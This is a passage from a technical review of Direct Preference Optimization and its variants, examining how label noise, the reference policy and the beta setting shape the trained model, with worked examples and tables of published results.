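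A separate reward model fitted to the same labels has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. The KL penalty then only has to counter a finite reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation for why DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. RLHF's advantage comes from how people train reward models rather than from the RLHF objective, so a DPO developer could in principle recover it by other means.

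### Shared parameters and early stopping

The single-label argument assumes that training can fit each pair separately and run indefinitely. But a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, and developers usually stop training after one or a few epochs (passes through the data).

Shared parameters help keep the model close to its reference when a dataset contains many similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs all contrast a concise answer with a rambling one, and 80 of the labels favour the concise answer. If the network can't tell these pairs apart, it has to give them all the same margin, and the loss is lowest when that margin is 1.39, as it would be for a single pair with the same 100 labels. Label noise strengthens this limit. If everyone truly preferred concise answers, a flip rate of 10% would cap the common margin at 2.20, whereas clean labels would leave it unbounded.

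This protection lasts only while the network gives every pair the same margin. Once that common margin reaches 1.39, the loss can fall further only if the network learns details that distinguish the 20 minority pairs from the rest. If it can match every label, scaling up the margins pushes the loss towards zero, so there is no finite optimum. A model with billions of parameters can often memorise tens of thousands of pairs if trained for long enough.

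Much of what keeps the model close to its reference is therefore early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept as an extra form of regularisation. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measured how far DPO moves the model from its reference in a single epoch. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and compared DPO with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty computed on responses drawn from the current model. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

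| Model size | Method | KL from the reference (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 nats means the trained model gave each token it produced, on a geometric average, at least 3.7 times the probability the reference gave it. The model moved this far from the reference in one epoch of DPO, with the reference policy in the loss throughout. Adding an explicit penalty cut the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. When Song and colleagues extended training to five epochs, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference.

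The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where three runs of each method had standard deviations of about 2.5 points. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. These experiments used existing preference data and didn't vary the share of wrong labels, so they show that DPO only loosely keeps the model close to its reference, but not how much label noise weakens that constraint.

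### Identity Preference Optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the infinite margin to the log-odds, which have no upper limit as a preference approaches 100%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF in which a response's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the reference policy. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so at the optimum no response can be more than exp(1/β) times as probable as under the reference.

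The same algebra that gives the DPO loss then gives a squared loss. In terms of the implicit reward margin u, and up to a constant factor, the IPO loss is the average over the dataset of

(u − ½)²

IPO gives every recorded label a target margin of one half, which corresponds to a shift of 1/(2β) nats. When two responses have equal reference probabilities and the preference is unanimous, DPO ends up with all its probability on the winner at any β. IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.52 when β is 5, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 0.1, so the developer can again use β to control the distance from the reference.

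IPO limits the harm a wrong label can do, but the harm can still be large. A wrong label sets the target margin at −½. With a β of 0.1, the worse response is then about 148 times as probable relative to the better one as it was under the reference. If a pair has many labels and a share q of them favours y, the squared loss is lowest at a margin of q − ½. Random flips at rate ε multiply this margin by exactly 1 − 2ε, whatever the strength of the preference. A flip rate of 20% therefore has the same effect on IPO's ideal solution as raising β by two-thirds. Under DPO, by contrast, flips compress large margins more than small ones.

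*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies a drawback of IPO's uniform target. IPO pushes a nearly tied pair towards the same margin as a pair in which one response is far better, so it amplifies hard pairs and dampens easy ones. If an easy pair's margin has already passed the target of one half, the squared loss pulls it back. This criticism is strongest when the data contain enough similar pairs for DPO to estimate different margins. If each pair has only one label and no similar pairs, DPO's target is just as uniform, because it is infinite for every pair.

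IPO's finite target may also be too small to change which response the model ranks higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model at the IPO optimum ranks a pair as labelled only if the shift of 1/(2β) exceeds the log-probability gap by which the reference policy favours the rejected response. With a β of 0.1, IPO cannot correct a gap of more than 5 nats.

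Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small tables of responses and left language models to future work. In an example with four responses and partly circular preferences, they report that DPO chose a response that wins one comparison 99% of the time but loses two others, while IPO chose a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time. If the data compare all pairs equally often and the reference is uniform, both methods rank responses by their average win rate, so both should choose the one IPO chose. Sampling or incomplete training, rather than the two losses, must explain the difference.

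IPO also doesn't meet the second condition. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value.

### Responses that nobody compared

When a dataset compares only two of three responses, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities and leaves the third free. Song and colleagues proved a stronger result. They showed that the policy may be infinitely far from the reference even if the implicit reward is nearly correct in absolute level for responses drawn from the reference policy. Preference labels cannot ensure that level of accuracy.

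Their construction has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose it gives each of the first two a probability of 0.5, their true rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The optimal probabilities are then 0.73, 0.27 and 0. If the implicit rewards of the first two responses each fall by 0.1, the margin between them doesn't change, so the DPO loss stays the same. But their probabilities fall to 0.66 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived.

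Up to 1 − exp(−e/β) of the probability can leak, where e is the error in the implicit reward. With an error of 0.1, up to about 10% can leak when β is 1 and 63% when β is 0.1. If label noise raises the error to 0.3, these limits rise to about 26% and 95%.

A real language model gives every text some positive probability, so the divergence is large but finite. If the reference probability of the third response were exp(−100), the policy in the example would have a KL divergence of about 9.3 nats, compared with 0.11 at the optimum. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists among those that fit the data, not that gradient descent from the reference would find it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO has no preference signal for a response that never appears in the dataset, so any change in that response's probability is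 a side effect of fitting the others.

Song and colleagues proved that IPO fails in the same way, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already shown that its loss has infinitely many minimisers when the data leave out a response.

Unlike DPO, RLHF can guarantee a limit on how far the policy moves from its reference. If every score from the reward model lies between −R and R, a policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective can gain at most 2R in average reward, so its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. This bound doesn't depend on the labels, so it holds even if every label is wrong. It does require successful optimisation and a bounded reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail as DPO does if the reward model's scores were unbounded, but developers routinely clip or normalise the scores.

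DPO has a performance guarantee if the reference policy covers every policy in the class, meaning that no policy makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference does. The loss in performance is then at most of order C times the error in the implicit reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, at least one response has a reference probability below 10⁻²⁴⁹. An unrestricted policy can put all its probability on that response, so C exceeds 10²⁴⁹. Any useful guarantee for a language model must therefore rely on similarities between responses, which let a model learn about one text from labels on another.

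### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. If the preferred response's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the rejected one's falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss doesn't change. In practice both probabilities often fall, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which both tend to zero, and looks for penalties that would prevent it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out pairs and found that the probabilities of both responses dropped sharply, so displacement also occurs outside the training examples.

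As the model moves away from the reference policy, the average implicit reward of the reference policy's own responses must become negative. This explains the drop in the implicit reward of preferred responses if the reference policy generated mainly those. Song and colleagues object that developers more naturally use the reference policy to generate both responses in a pair. The average then covers both preferred and rejected responses, so it can become negative without the preferred responses' reward falling.

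*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that DPO raises the probability of a response when its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate that the current model implies. With one pair per prompt, the preferred response has won its only comparison, so the direct effect of its label is always to raise its probability. If its probability falls, the fall must come from updates for other pairs or from parameters that the two responses share with other texts.

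The running example shows how shared parameters can do this. Suppose a model scores A, B and C as 2w, w and 0, where w is its only adjustable parameter, and the reference gives all three equal probability. The dataset compares only B with C, and the labels match the true preference for B. At a β of 1, the loss is lowest at w = 1, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. B and C have both become less probable than under the reference, and the probability they lost has gone to A, which is not in the data. Displacement has improved the model here because A happens to be the best response.

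If the dataset contains one comparison, between A and B, and its label wrongly favours B, w becomes negative. At w = −1, A has a probability of 0.09, B has 0.24 and C has 0.67, and with further training C's probability approaches 1. Both labelled responses lose probability again, but in this example the wrong label causes that probability to go to C, the worst response. A single label favours B 27% of the time through ordinary variation alone, and 36% of the time with a flip rate of 20%.

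Song and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, without added flips. In the first simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 preference pairs covered half of them. DPO and an RLHF method both lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the data again covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, although the labels contained no information about their quality.

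Pairs of similar responses seem especially prone to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several works that reached this conclusion, although they measured similarity in different ways. Similar pairs may also be ambiguous, and a forced choice between ambiguous responses gives little information but may move the model considerably. Other similar pairs have a clear answer, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ by one digit, only one of which is right. The same paper cites reports that DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so any probability a correct solution loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

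### Chi-squared preference optimization

Restoring the KL penalty in full would still leave some problems with unseen responses, because the penalty is weak against responses that are rare under the reference. If the reference gives a bad response a probability of exp(−20), about two in a billion, and the trained policy gives it 0.05, that response adds only 0.85 nats to the KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) instead of the average of its logarithm. The same bad response adds about 1.2 million to the average ratio.

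The reason for penalizing chi-squared divergence is that it limits how badly a reward learned from the reference policy's responses can mislead another policy. If the reward is accurate on those responses, its error on the new policy's responses grows at most with the square root of one plus the divergence. The penalty is therefore highest where the data provide the least evidence that the reward is accurate.

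The resulting method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. If z is the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability, DPO uses β log z as the implicit reward and χPO uses β(z + log z). χPO keeps the logarithm because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that turns rewards into policies. When z is large, the added z term dominates. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the KL optimum can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference, while the χPO optimum can make it at most about 11 times as probable.

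Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, called Safe, Good, Bad and Other. The learner considers two possible reward functions, which differ only in whether Good or Bad has the reward of 1. With ten pairs drawn from the reference policy, there is a 12% chance that neither Good nor Bad appears in the data. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. In that case, with β = 0.1, the formulas give the following probabilities.

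| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. DPO has also lowered the probability of both responses that can appear in the data, Safe and Other, so the example also shows likelihood displacement. In this small version, raising β to 0.5 would fix DPO, bringing its average reward to about 0.34, but Huang and colleagues use a more complex construction to show that no choice of β works in general.

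The bad outcome in this example can occur without wrong labels, but noise makes it more likely. Suppose the data include one comparison of Good with Safe. The label favours Safe 38% of the time without flips and 43% of the time with a flip rate of 20%. When it does, the learner chooses the wrong reward function. χPO limits the harm from this mistake but doesn't make it less common.

Its guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With n pairs, the shortfall in true average reward is, with high probability, at most of order

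V · exp(2R) · √(C(π′) · log|Π| / n)

Here R is the largest possible true reward, V is a bound on differences in implicit reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C(π′), the coverage of π′, is the average of π′(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from π′. This bound involves the coverage of only π′, whereas DPO's bounds involve the coverage of every policy in the class.

This result holds only if the reference policy generates the pairs, whereas many public datasets contain responses from other models. The labels must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy class must include the optimum of the new penalised objective. The best β depends on C(π′), which the developer doesn't know, and a β chosen without it gives a weaker bound. The factor exp(2R) grows from about 7 when rewards reach 1 to about 22,000 when they reach 5.

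χPO also leaves the single-label problem largely in place. Its loss still falls as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because log z has no lower limit. Huang and colleagues clip the margin at 2R, but this can be a loose limit. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, R = 1 and β = 0.1, one wrong label can still reduce the better response's probability to about one in 65 million before the clip takes effect.

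*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses wrong labels by keeping the chi-squared restraint and replacing the logarithmic loss with the squared error between the predicted preference probability and the label. The squared error on one label can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The paper proves that when labels are flipped at random, the method's error still depends on the coverage of a single policy and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It also gives a guarantee for a harsher model in which each label has some chance of coming from an arbitrary distribution.

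The change reduces the influence of labels that the model confidently contradicts. At a margin of −4, the gradient weight under DPO is 0.98, up from 0.5 at the starting margin of zero. Under the squared error it is about 0.03, down from 0.25. Such a label therefore has little effect if it is wrong, but also if it is right and the model has learned the opposite from earlier errors.

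## How the reference policy and noisy labels combine

Before training, the reference policy already gives a higher probability to one response in every pair, and the labels may favour the other. At the DPO optimum, β determines which response the trained policy favours. Random flips weaken the labels' influence, which hurts when the labels are right but can help when they are wrong.

### The reference as prior and the labels as evidence

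When a share q of many labels on a pair favours y_w over y_l, the implicit reward margin settles at the log-odds of q. The margin is β times the rise in y_w's log-probability relative to y_l, which starts at −g, where g is the reference gap. At the optimum, therefore,

β · [log(π⋆(y_w|x) / π⋆(y_l|x)) + g] = log(q / (1 − q))

Dividing by β, subtracting g and exponentiating gives the odds of the two responses under the trained model:

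π⋆(y_w|x) / π⋆(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) · (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues derived this formula in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and proved that it also holds for RLHF when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The trained model gives y_w the higher probability only if log(q / (1 − q)) exceeds β · g.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence to give posterior odds. A person could start with the reference odds that y_w is the better response, then hear from independent witnesses who are each right with probability q and all name y_w. Each witness would multiply the odds by q / (1 − q), so the odds would reach the DPO optimum after 1/β witnesses. That is ten witnesses when β is 0.1 and a hundred when β is 0.01.

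The analogy is limited because enough data eventually outweighs the prior in Bayesian inference, whereas extra labels in DPO make the estimate of q more precise but leave the exponent 1/β unchanged. A thousand labels split 800 to 200 therefore have the same optimum as ten labels split 8 to 2. A single label can move the model further than either set, because no label opposes it and so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

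A language model's probability for a text depends on how common such text was in training and on how long it is, so the reference odds are also not an estimate of which response is better.

### The largest reference gap that noisy labels can overturn

Random flips cap the margin at log((1 − ε) / ε), so training on the labels cannot reverse a reference gap above log((1 − ε) / ε) / β, however clear the true preference is. At a flip rate of 20%, the cap is 1.39, so with a β of 0.1 the largest gap that training can reverse is 13.9 nats.

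| β | Limit at ε = 1% (nats) | Limit at ε = 10% | Limit at ε = 20% | Limit at ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 46.0 | 22.0 | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 91.9 | 43.9 | 27.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 459.5 | 219.7 | 138.6 | 40.5 |

Weaker preferences can overturn only smaller gaps in the reference policy. If the reference policy favours y_l over y_w by 10 nats and β is 0.1, the labels must have log-odds above 1 to reverse that ordering, so more than 73% of them must favour y_w. A true preference of just over 73% is enough when the labels are clean, but it has to exceed 88% when 20% of them are flipped.

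These limits apply when the model averages over many labels on the same or similar pairs. If the model can fit every label separately, long enough training will overturn any gap, so the outcome depends on when training stops. Chen and colleagues show that a pair's ranking becomes correct only once its loss falls to −log σ(βg), where g is the gap. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. At a β of 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 to overturn a gap of 10 nats, and to 0.007 to overturn a gap of 50 nats.

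Some real gaps are far larger than that. Chen and colleagues list pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for which a reference model with 2.8 billion parameters had gaps of 419 to 458 nats. In the pair with the largest gap, a user is finishing a conversation about VPN services. The rejected reply is "You're welcome." and the preferred one is a long paragraph of further advice. Overturning this gap would require label odds of nearly 10²⁰ to 1 at a β of 0.1, or about 97 to 1 at a β of 0.01. Even the lower odds are impossible if the flip rate is slightly above 1%. After training, three of the listed pairs had losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, averaged over three runs. All three exceed the starting value of 0.69, which suggests that DPO had moved the model away from these labels.

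### When the reference helps and when it hurts

The same formula can support or weaken the case for the reference, depending on whether the labels or the reference are mistaken. In the running example, A has a true reward of 2 and C has a true reward of 0. Suppose that the labels compare only these two responses and that the reference gives A a probability of 0.05 and C a probability of 0.80, a gap of 2.77 nats. With clean labels, DPO ranks A above C whenever β is below 0.72. A flip rate of 20% cuts the log-odds of A being preferred from 2 to 0.99, so β has to be below 0.36. At a β of 0.5, DPO would therefore correct the reference's mistake with clean labels but not with noisy ones.

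Now suppose that the reference gives A a probability of 0.80 and C a probability of 0.05, while annotators overrate C by 2.5 points because it is longer. The labels then favour C with log-odds of 0.5. At a β of 0.5, the reference keeps A about six times as probable as C. C overtakes A only when β falls below 0.18, and at a β of 0.1 C is nine times as probable as A.

The weight the reference deserves therefore depends on how often it is right when it contradicts the labels. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Llama-3-8B as references on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. Even a version already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

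If 20% of those labels were wrong, independently of the reference's own errors, the reference would rank about 58% of pairs correctly. Where the reference and a label disagreed, the label would be right 74% of the time. The reference would be right more often than the label on these pairs only if more than about 34% of labels were wrong.

This calculation treats all disagreements alike, but the reference outweighs the labels only when its gap is large. If most large gaps coincided with obvious labelling mistakes, the reference could be a valuable safeguard despite performing poorly on average. Suppose that 80% of the labels on a pair wrongly favour a garbled response over a fluent one, and that the reference favours the fluent one by 60 nats. At a β of 0.1, the labels shift the relative log-probability by only 13.9 nats, so the garbled response stays 46 nats behind. But a difference in length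 can also produce a large gap, as in the VPN example. The case for relying on the reference is therefore stronger when one response is incoherent than when both are competent but differ in length.

The protection is partial in any case. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ordinary DPO trained with 10% of labels randomly flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%.

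Yuan and colleagues see the opposite danger, that the reference weakens correct labels, and call it premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference favors the rejected response by 3 nats. After training has shifted the pair by 2 nats toward the preferred response, the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. The effect is much weaker at the values of β that developers normally use. At a β of 0.1, the same shift leaves the weight at 0.45, and the weight reaches 0.12 only after a shift of 20 nats. For gaps of hundreds of nats, though, the weight would still fall long before the ranking changed.

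The proposed remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. The Hybrid-DPO paper acknowledges that this could amplify noise when the label is wrong and the reference is right.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Ranking accuracy is the share for which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Any positive margin counts towards reward accuracy, but a correct ranking requires a margin above β · g.

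At the optimum for separate pairs, a random flip rate below 50% shrinks every margin without changing its sign, so reward accuracy, judged against the true preferences, stays the same. Ranking accuracy can still fall because some margins may no longer exceed β · g.

In practice, researchers calculate reward accuracy from test labels that also contain noise, which limits the score any model can reach. Wills and colleagues show that this maximum is the larger of q and 1 − q, averaged over pairs. If 90% of people prefer the better response in every pair and the flip rate is 20%, no model can score above 74%. A reward accuracy of 74% could come from a perfect model with noisy test labels or a mediocre model with clean ones.

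Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on samples of 1,000 pairs from six datasets. Most models with preference training scored below 60%. For two of them, the results also cover the model before DPO. On the human-labelled Alpaca Farm pairs, DPO raised Zephyr-7B from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tülu 2 7B from 41.9% to 42.1%. Scores can fall below 50% because annotators often choose the longer response, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length brought all four scores to between 53% and 55%, but DPO still changed each model's score by no more than 0.2 points.

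Chen and colleagues also used the reference-odds formula to estimate what these models would score at the optimum. Their median estimate for Zephyr and Tülu 2, across values of β from 0.01 to 10, was 99%. This looks too high because each Alpaca Farm pair has only four raters, and the calculation assigns a preference of about 1,000 to 1 when they are unanimous. Four raters would all agree 41% of the time even if the true preference were only 80%.

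The lowest estimate, 90%, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At a β of 10, odds of 1,000 to 1 can overturn a gap of at most 0.7 nats, so the formula should give a result close to the reference's 42%. This calculation affects the reported shortfall from the ideal but not the low observed accuracies.

Training experiments by Chen and colleagues show more directly how seldom DPO changes a ranking. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic data, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

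Yuan and colleagues later found similar ranking accuracy with a newer model and different data. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and the final ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for Hybrid-DPO. When the two models' responses to the same prompts were compared, Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of the time (the match with DPO's ranking accuracy is a coincidence).

Researchers disagree about whether low ranking accuracy matters, because a model can write good responses and still rank them below bad ones. Suppose a model normally answers a question with one of a huge number of good 200-token responses, whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1. Each response then has a probability of about exp(−200). If the model gives the useless reply "You're welcome." a probability of exp(−20), it will produce that reply about once in 500 million attempts, yet it ranks the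 reply above every good answer it normally writes. Correcting the ranking would hardly change the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because it motivated many preference-learning methods, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Wills and colleagues argue that reward accuracy is the more natural measure for DPO, since an unrestricted predictor that minimises the DPO loss also maximises reward accuracy. But they accept that high reward accuracy does not show that generated responses have improved either, partly because of likelihood displacement.

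Comparing ranking accuracy with win rate supports this caution. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through one epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 training prompts. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though test loss was still declining.

Chen and colleagues then trained models with the reference gap multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the factor was at least 1.25, which gives the reference more influence than it has in ordinary DPO. The researchers suspect that widening the margins too far from the reference damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

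### What happens as β falls

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured all three quantities while varying β. They started from two fine-tuned models, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, which also served as the references. They trained for up to three epochs on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of about 800 prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4, corrected for length.

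| Model | β | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | Before DPO | – | 0.435 | 7.57 |
| mistral-7b | 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 14.03 |
| mistral-7b | 0.05 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 13.29 |
| mistral-7b | 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 16.06 |
| mistral-7b | 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 16.25 |
| mistral-7b | 0.005 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 12.36 |
| tulu-2-7b | Before DPO | – | 0.439 | 8.50 |
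| tulu-2-7b | 0.1 | 0.773 | 0.462 | 9.38 |
| tulu-2-7b | 0.05 | 0.778 | 0.483 | 9.96 |
| tulu-2-7b | 0.02 | 0.766 | 0.536 | 10.46 |
| tulu-2-7b | 0.01 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 7.86 |
| tulu-2-7b | 0.005 | 0.750 | 0.680 | Degenerate output |

Ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell. The formula predicts this, because with a smaller β the same labels can overturn larger gaps. Reward accuracy changed much less, and for tulu-2-7b it fell slightly at the lowest values of β. At a β of 0.1, mistral-7b had learned the direction of most preferences (0.718) but still ranked slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly (0.495).

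Neither accuracy identified the best model. For mistral-7b, both were highest at a β of 0.005, where its AlpacaEval 2 score was the lowest of the five trained versions. At a β of 0.01, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b had the same ranking accuracy, 0.605, but mistral-7b got its best score while tulu-2-7b scored lower than it had before DPO.

With about 800 prompts, differences of less than a point are too small to show which of two neighbouring settings is better, such as 0.02 and 0.01 for mistral-7b. The decline at the smallest values is clearer, especially because tulu-2-7b stopped producing usable text.

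Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause. With a smaller β, more tokens had extreme changes in log-probability relative to the reference. A change of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. Among common tokens, DPO most reduced the probability of the marker that ends a response, and responses grew longer as β fell. At a β of 0.01, the average response from mistral-7b was 75% longer than before DPO. A less probable end marker makes short responses less probable, so part of the rise in ranking accuracy may reflect a learned preference for length.

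A length bias in the labels could produce the same pattern, since a smaller β amplifies systematic bias. The benchmark may not reveal the full effect, because GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results. The length correction removes only some of the preferences that the two sets of judgements share. Liu and colleagues also did not vary the flip rate, so their results do not show how the best β changes with the proportion of wrong labels.

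### Choosing β by data quality

The usual practical advice is to use a larger β for noisier data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting at 0.1, using 0.2 for noisy data, and using 0.01 only when the data is extremely clean and the developer wants a large change. Its stated reason is that DPO memorises individual pairs, whereas PPO averages over many samples.

The reference-odds formula instead supports a lower β when the noise consists of random flips and the model averages over many similar pairs, because the flips shrink the margins and a lower β offsets this. If the margins are small and the flip rate is 20%, a β of about 0.06 gives the policy that clean labels would have given at 0.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve the largest gap in the reference log-odds that the labels can overturn, from 13.9 nats to 6.9.

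The usual advice suits systematic bias and training that fits labels one at a time, because in both cases a larger β limits how far wrong labels move the model. Even a developer who knows the flip rate therefore can't choose β from it alone.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested whether the best β depends on data quality, which they defined by how close the two responses in a pair are. Their "low gap" set consisted of the original Anthropic pairs, in which both responses were fairly good. For the "high gap" set, they replaced each rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model. This difference between responses has no direct connection with the reference gap.

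With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the low-gap data reduced the win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, a larger β tended to help. Close pairs are probably harder to label, so the low-gap data, which worked best with a small β, may well have had the noisier labels. This contradicts the usual advice to use a larger β when labels are noisier, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of label noise because it also changed which responses the model learned to avoid.

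Wu and colleagues built a method around this finding. It starts from a β of 0.1 and adjusts it for each batch of training pairs:

β_batch = 0.1 · [1 + α · (M − M₀)]

Here M is the average implicit reward margin in the batch, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. A batch with larger margins than usual gets a larger β. This is awkward for flipped labels, because a pair that the model ranks contrary to its label has a negative margin, which lowers the batch's β and weakens the tie to the reference when the label looks doubtful.

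A filter partly compensates for this by sampling 80% of the pairs in each batch, favouring those whose margins are close to the running average. It is therefore more likely to drop pairs with unusually large positive margins and pairs with strongly negative margins, which Wu and colleagues regard as possible labelling errors.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the Anthropic dataset.

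| Method | Win rate, 410 million parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Adjusted β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Adjusted β and filter | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The filter helped the smaller model more than the adjusted β did, but the adjusted β helped the larger model more. Wu and colleagues found that removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients improved results more than other ways of filtering, and they suggest that these pairs are especially likely to have flipped labels. A large gradient can also come from a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet, so we can't tell from the improvement alone how many of the removed labels were wrong.

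Setting β separately for each pair made training less stable. When 40% of the pairs came from the high-gap set, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 29.2%. Adjusting β by batch raised the win rate to 34.9%, while adjusting β by pair lowered the win rate to 16.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, which receive extreme values of β when no other pairs in the batch moderate them.

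## Updating, replacing or removing the reference policy

DPO's derivation requires a reference that stays fixed and gives every response a positive probability, but the reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Researchers have tried using other models as the reference, changing the reference during training, and using losses that have no reference.

Let Δ be the trained model's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, and let g be the reference gap. The implicit reward margin is β(Δ + g), and the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(β(Δ + g)). Most alternatives change or remove g.

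### A weaker or stronger model as the reference

All of the algebra still holds if the reference is a different fixed model. The implicit reward then measures how far the trained model is from that model, so it no longer starts at zero. If β is 1 and the two models' log-probability gaps between the preferred and rejected responses differ by 3 nats, that pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which model has the larger gap, instead of 0.5.

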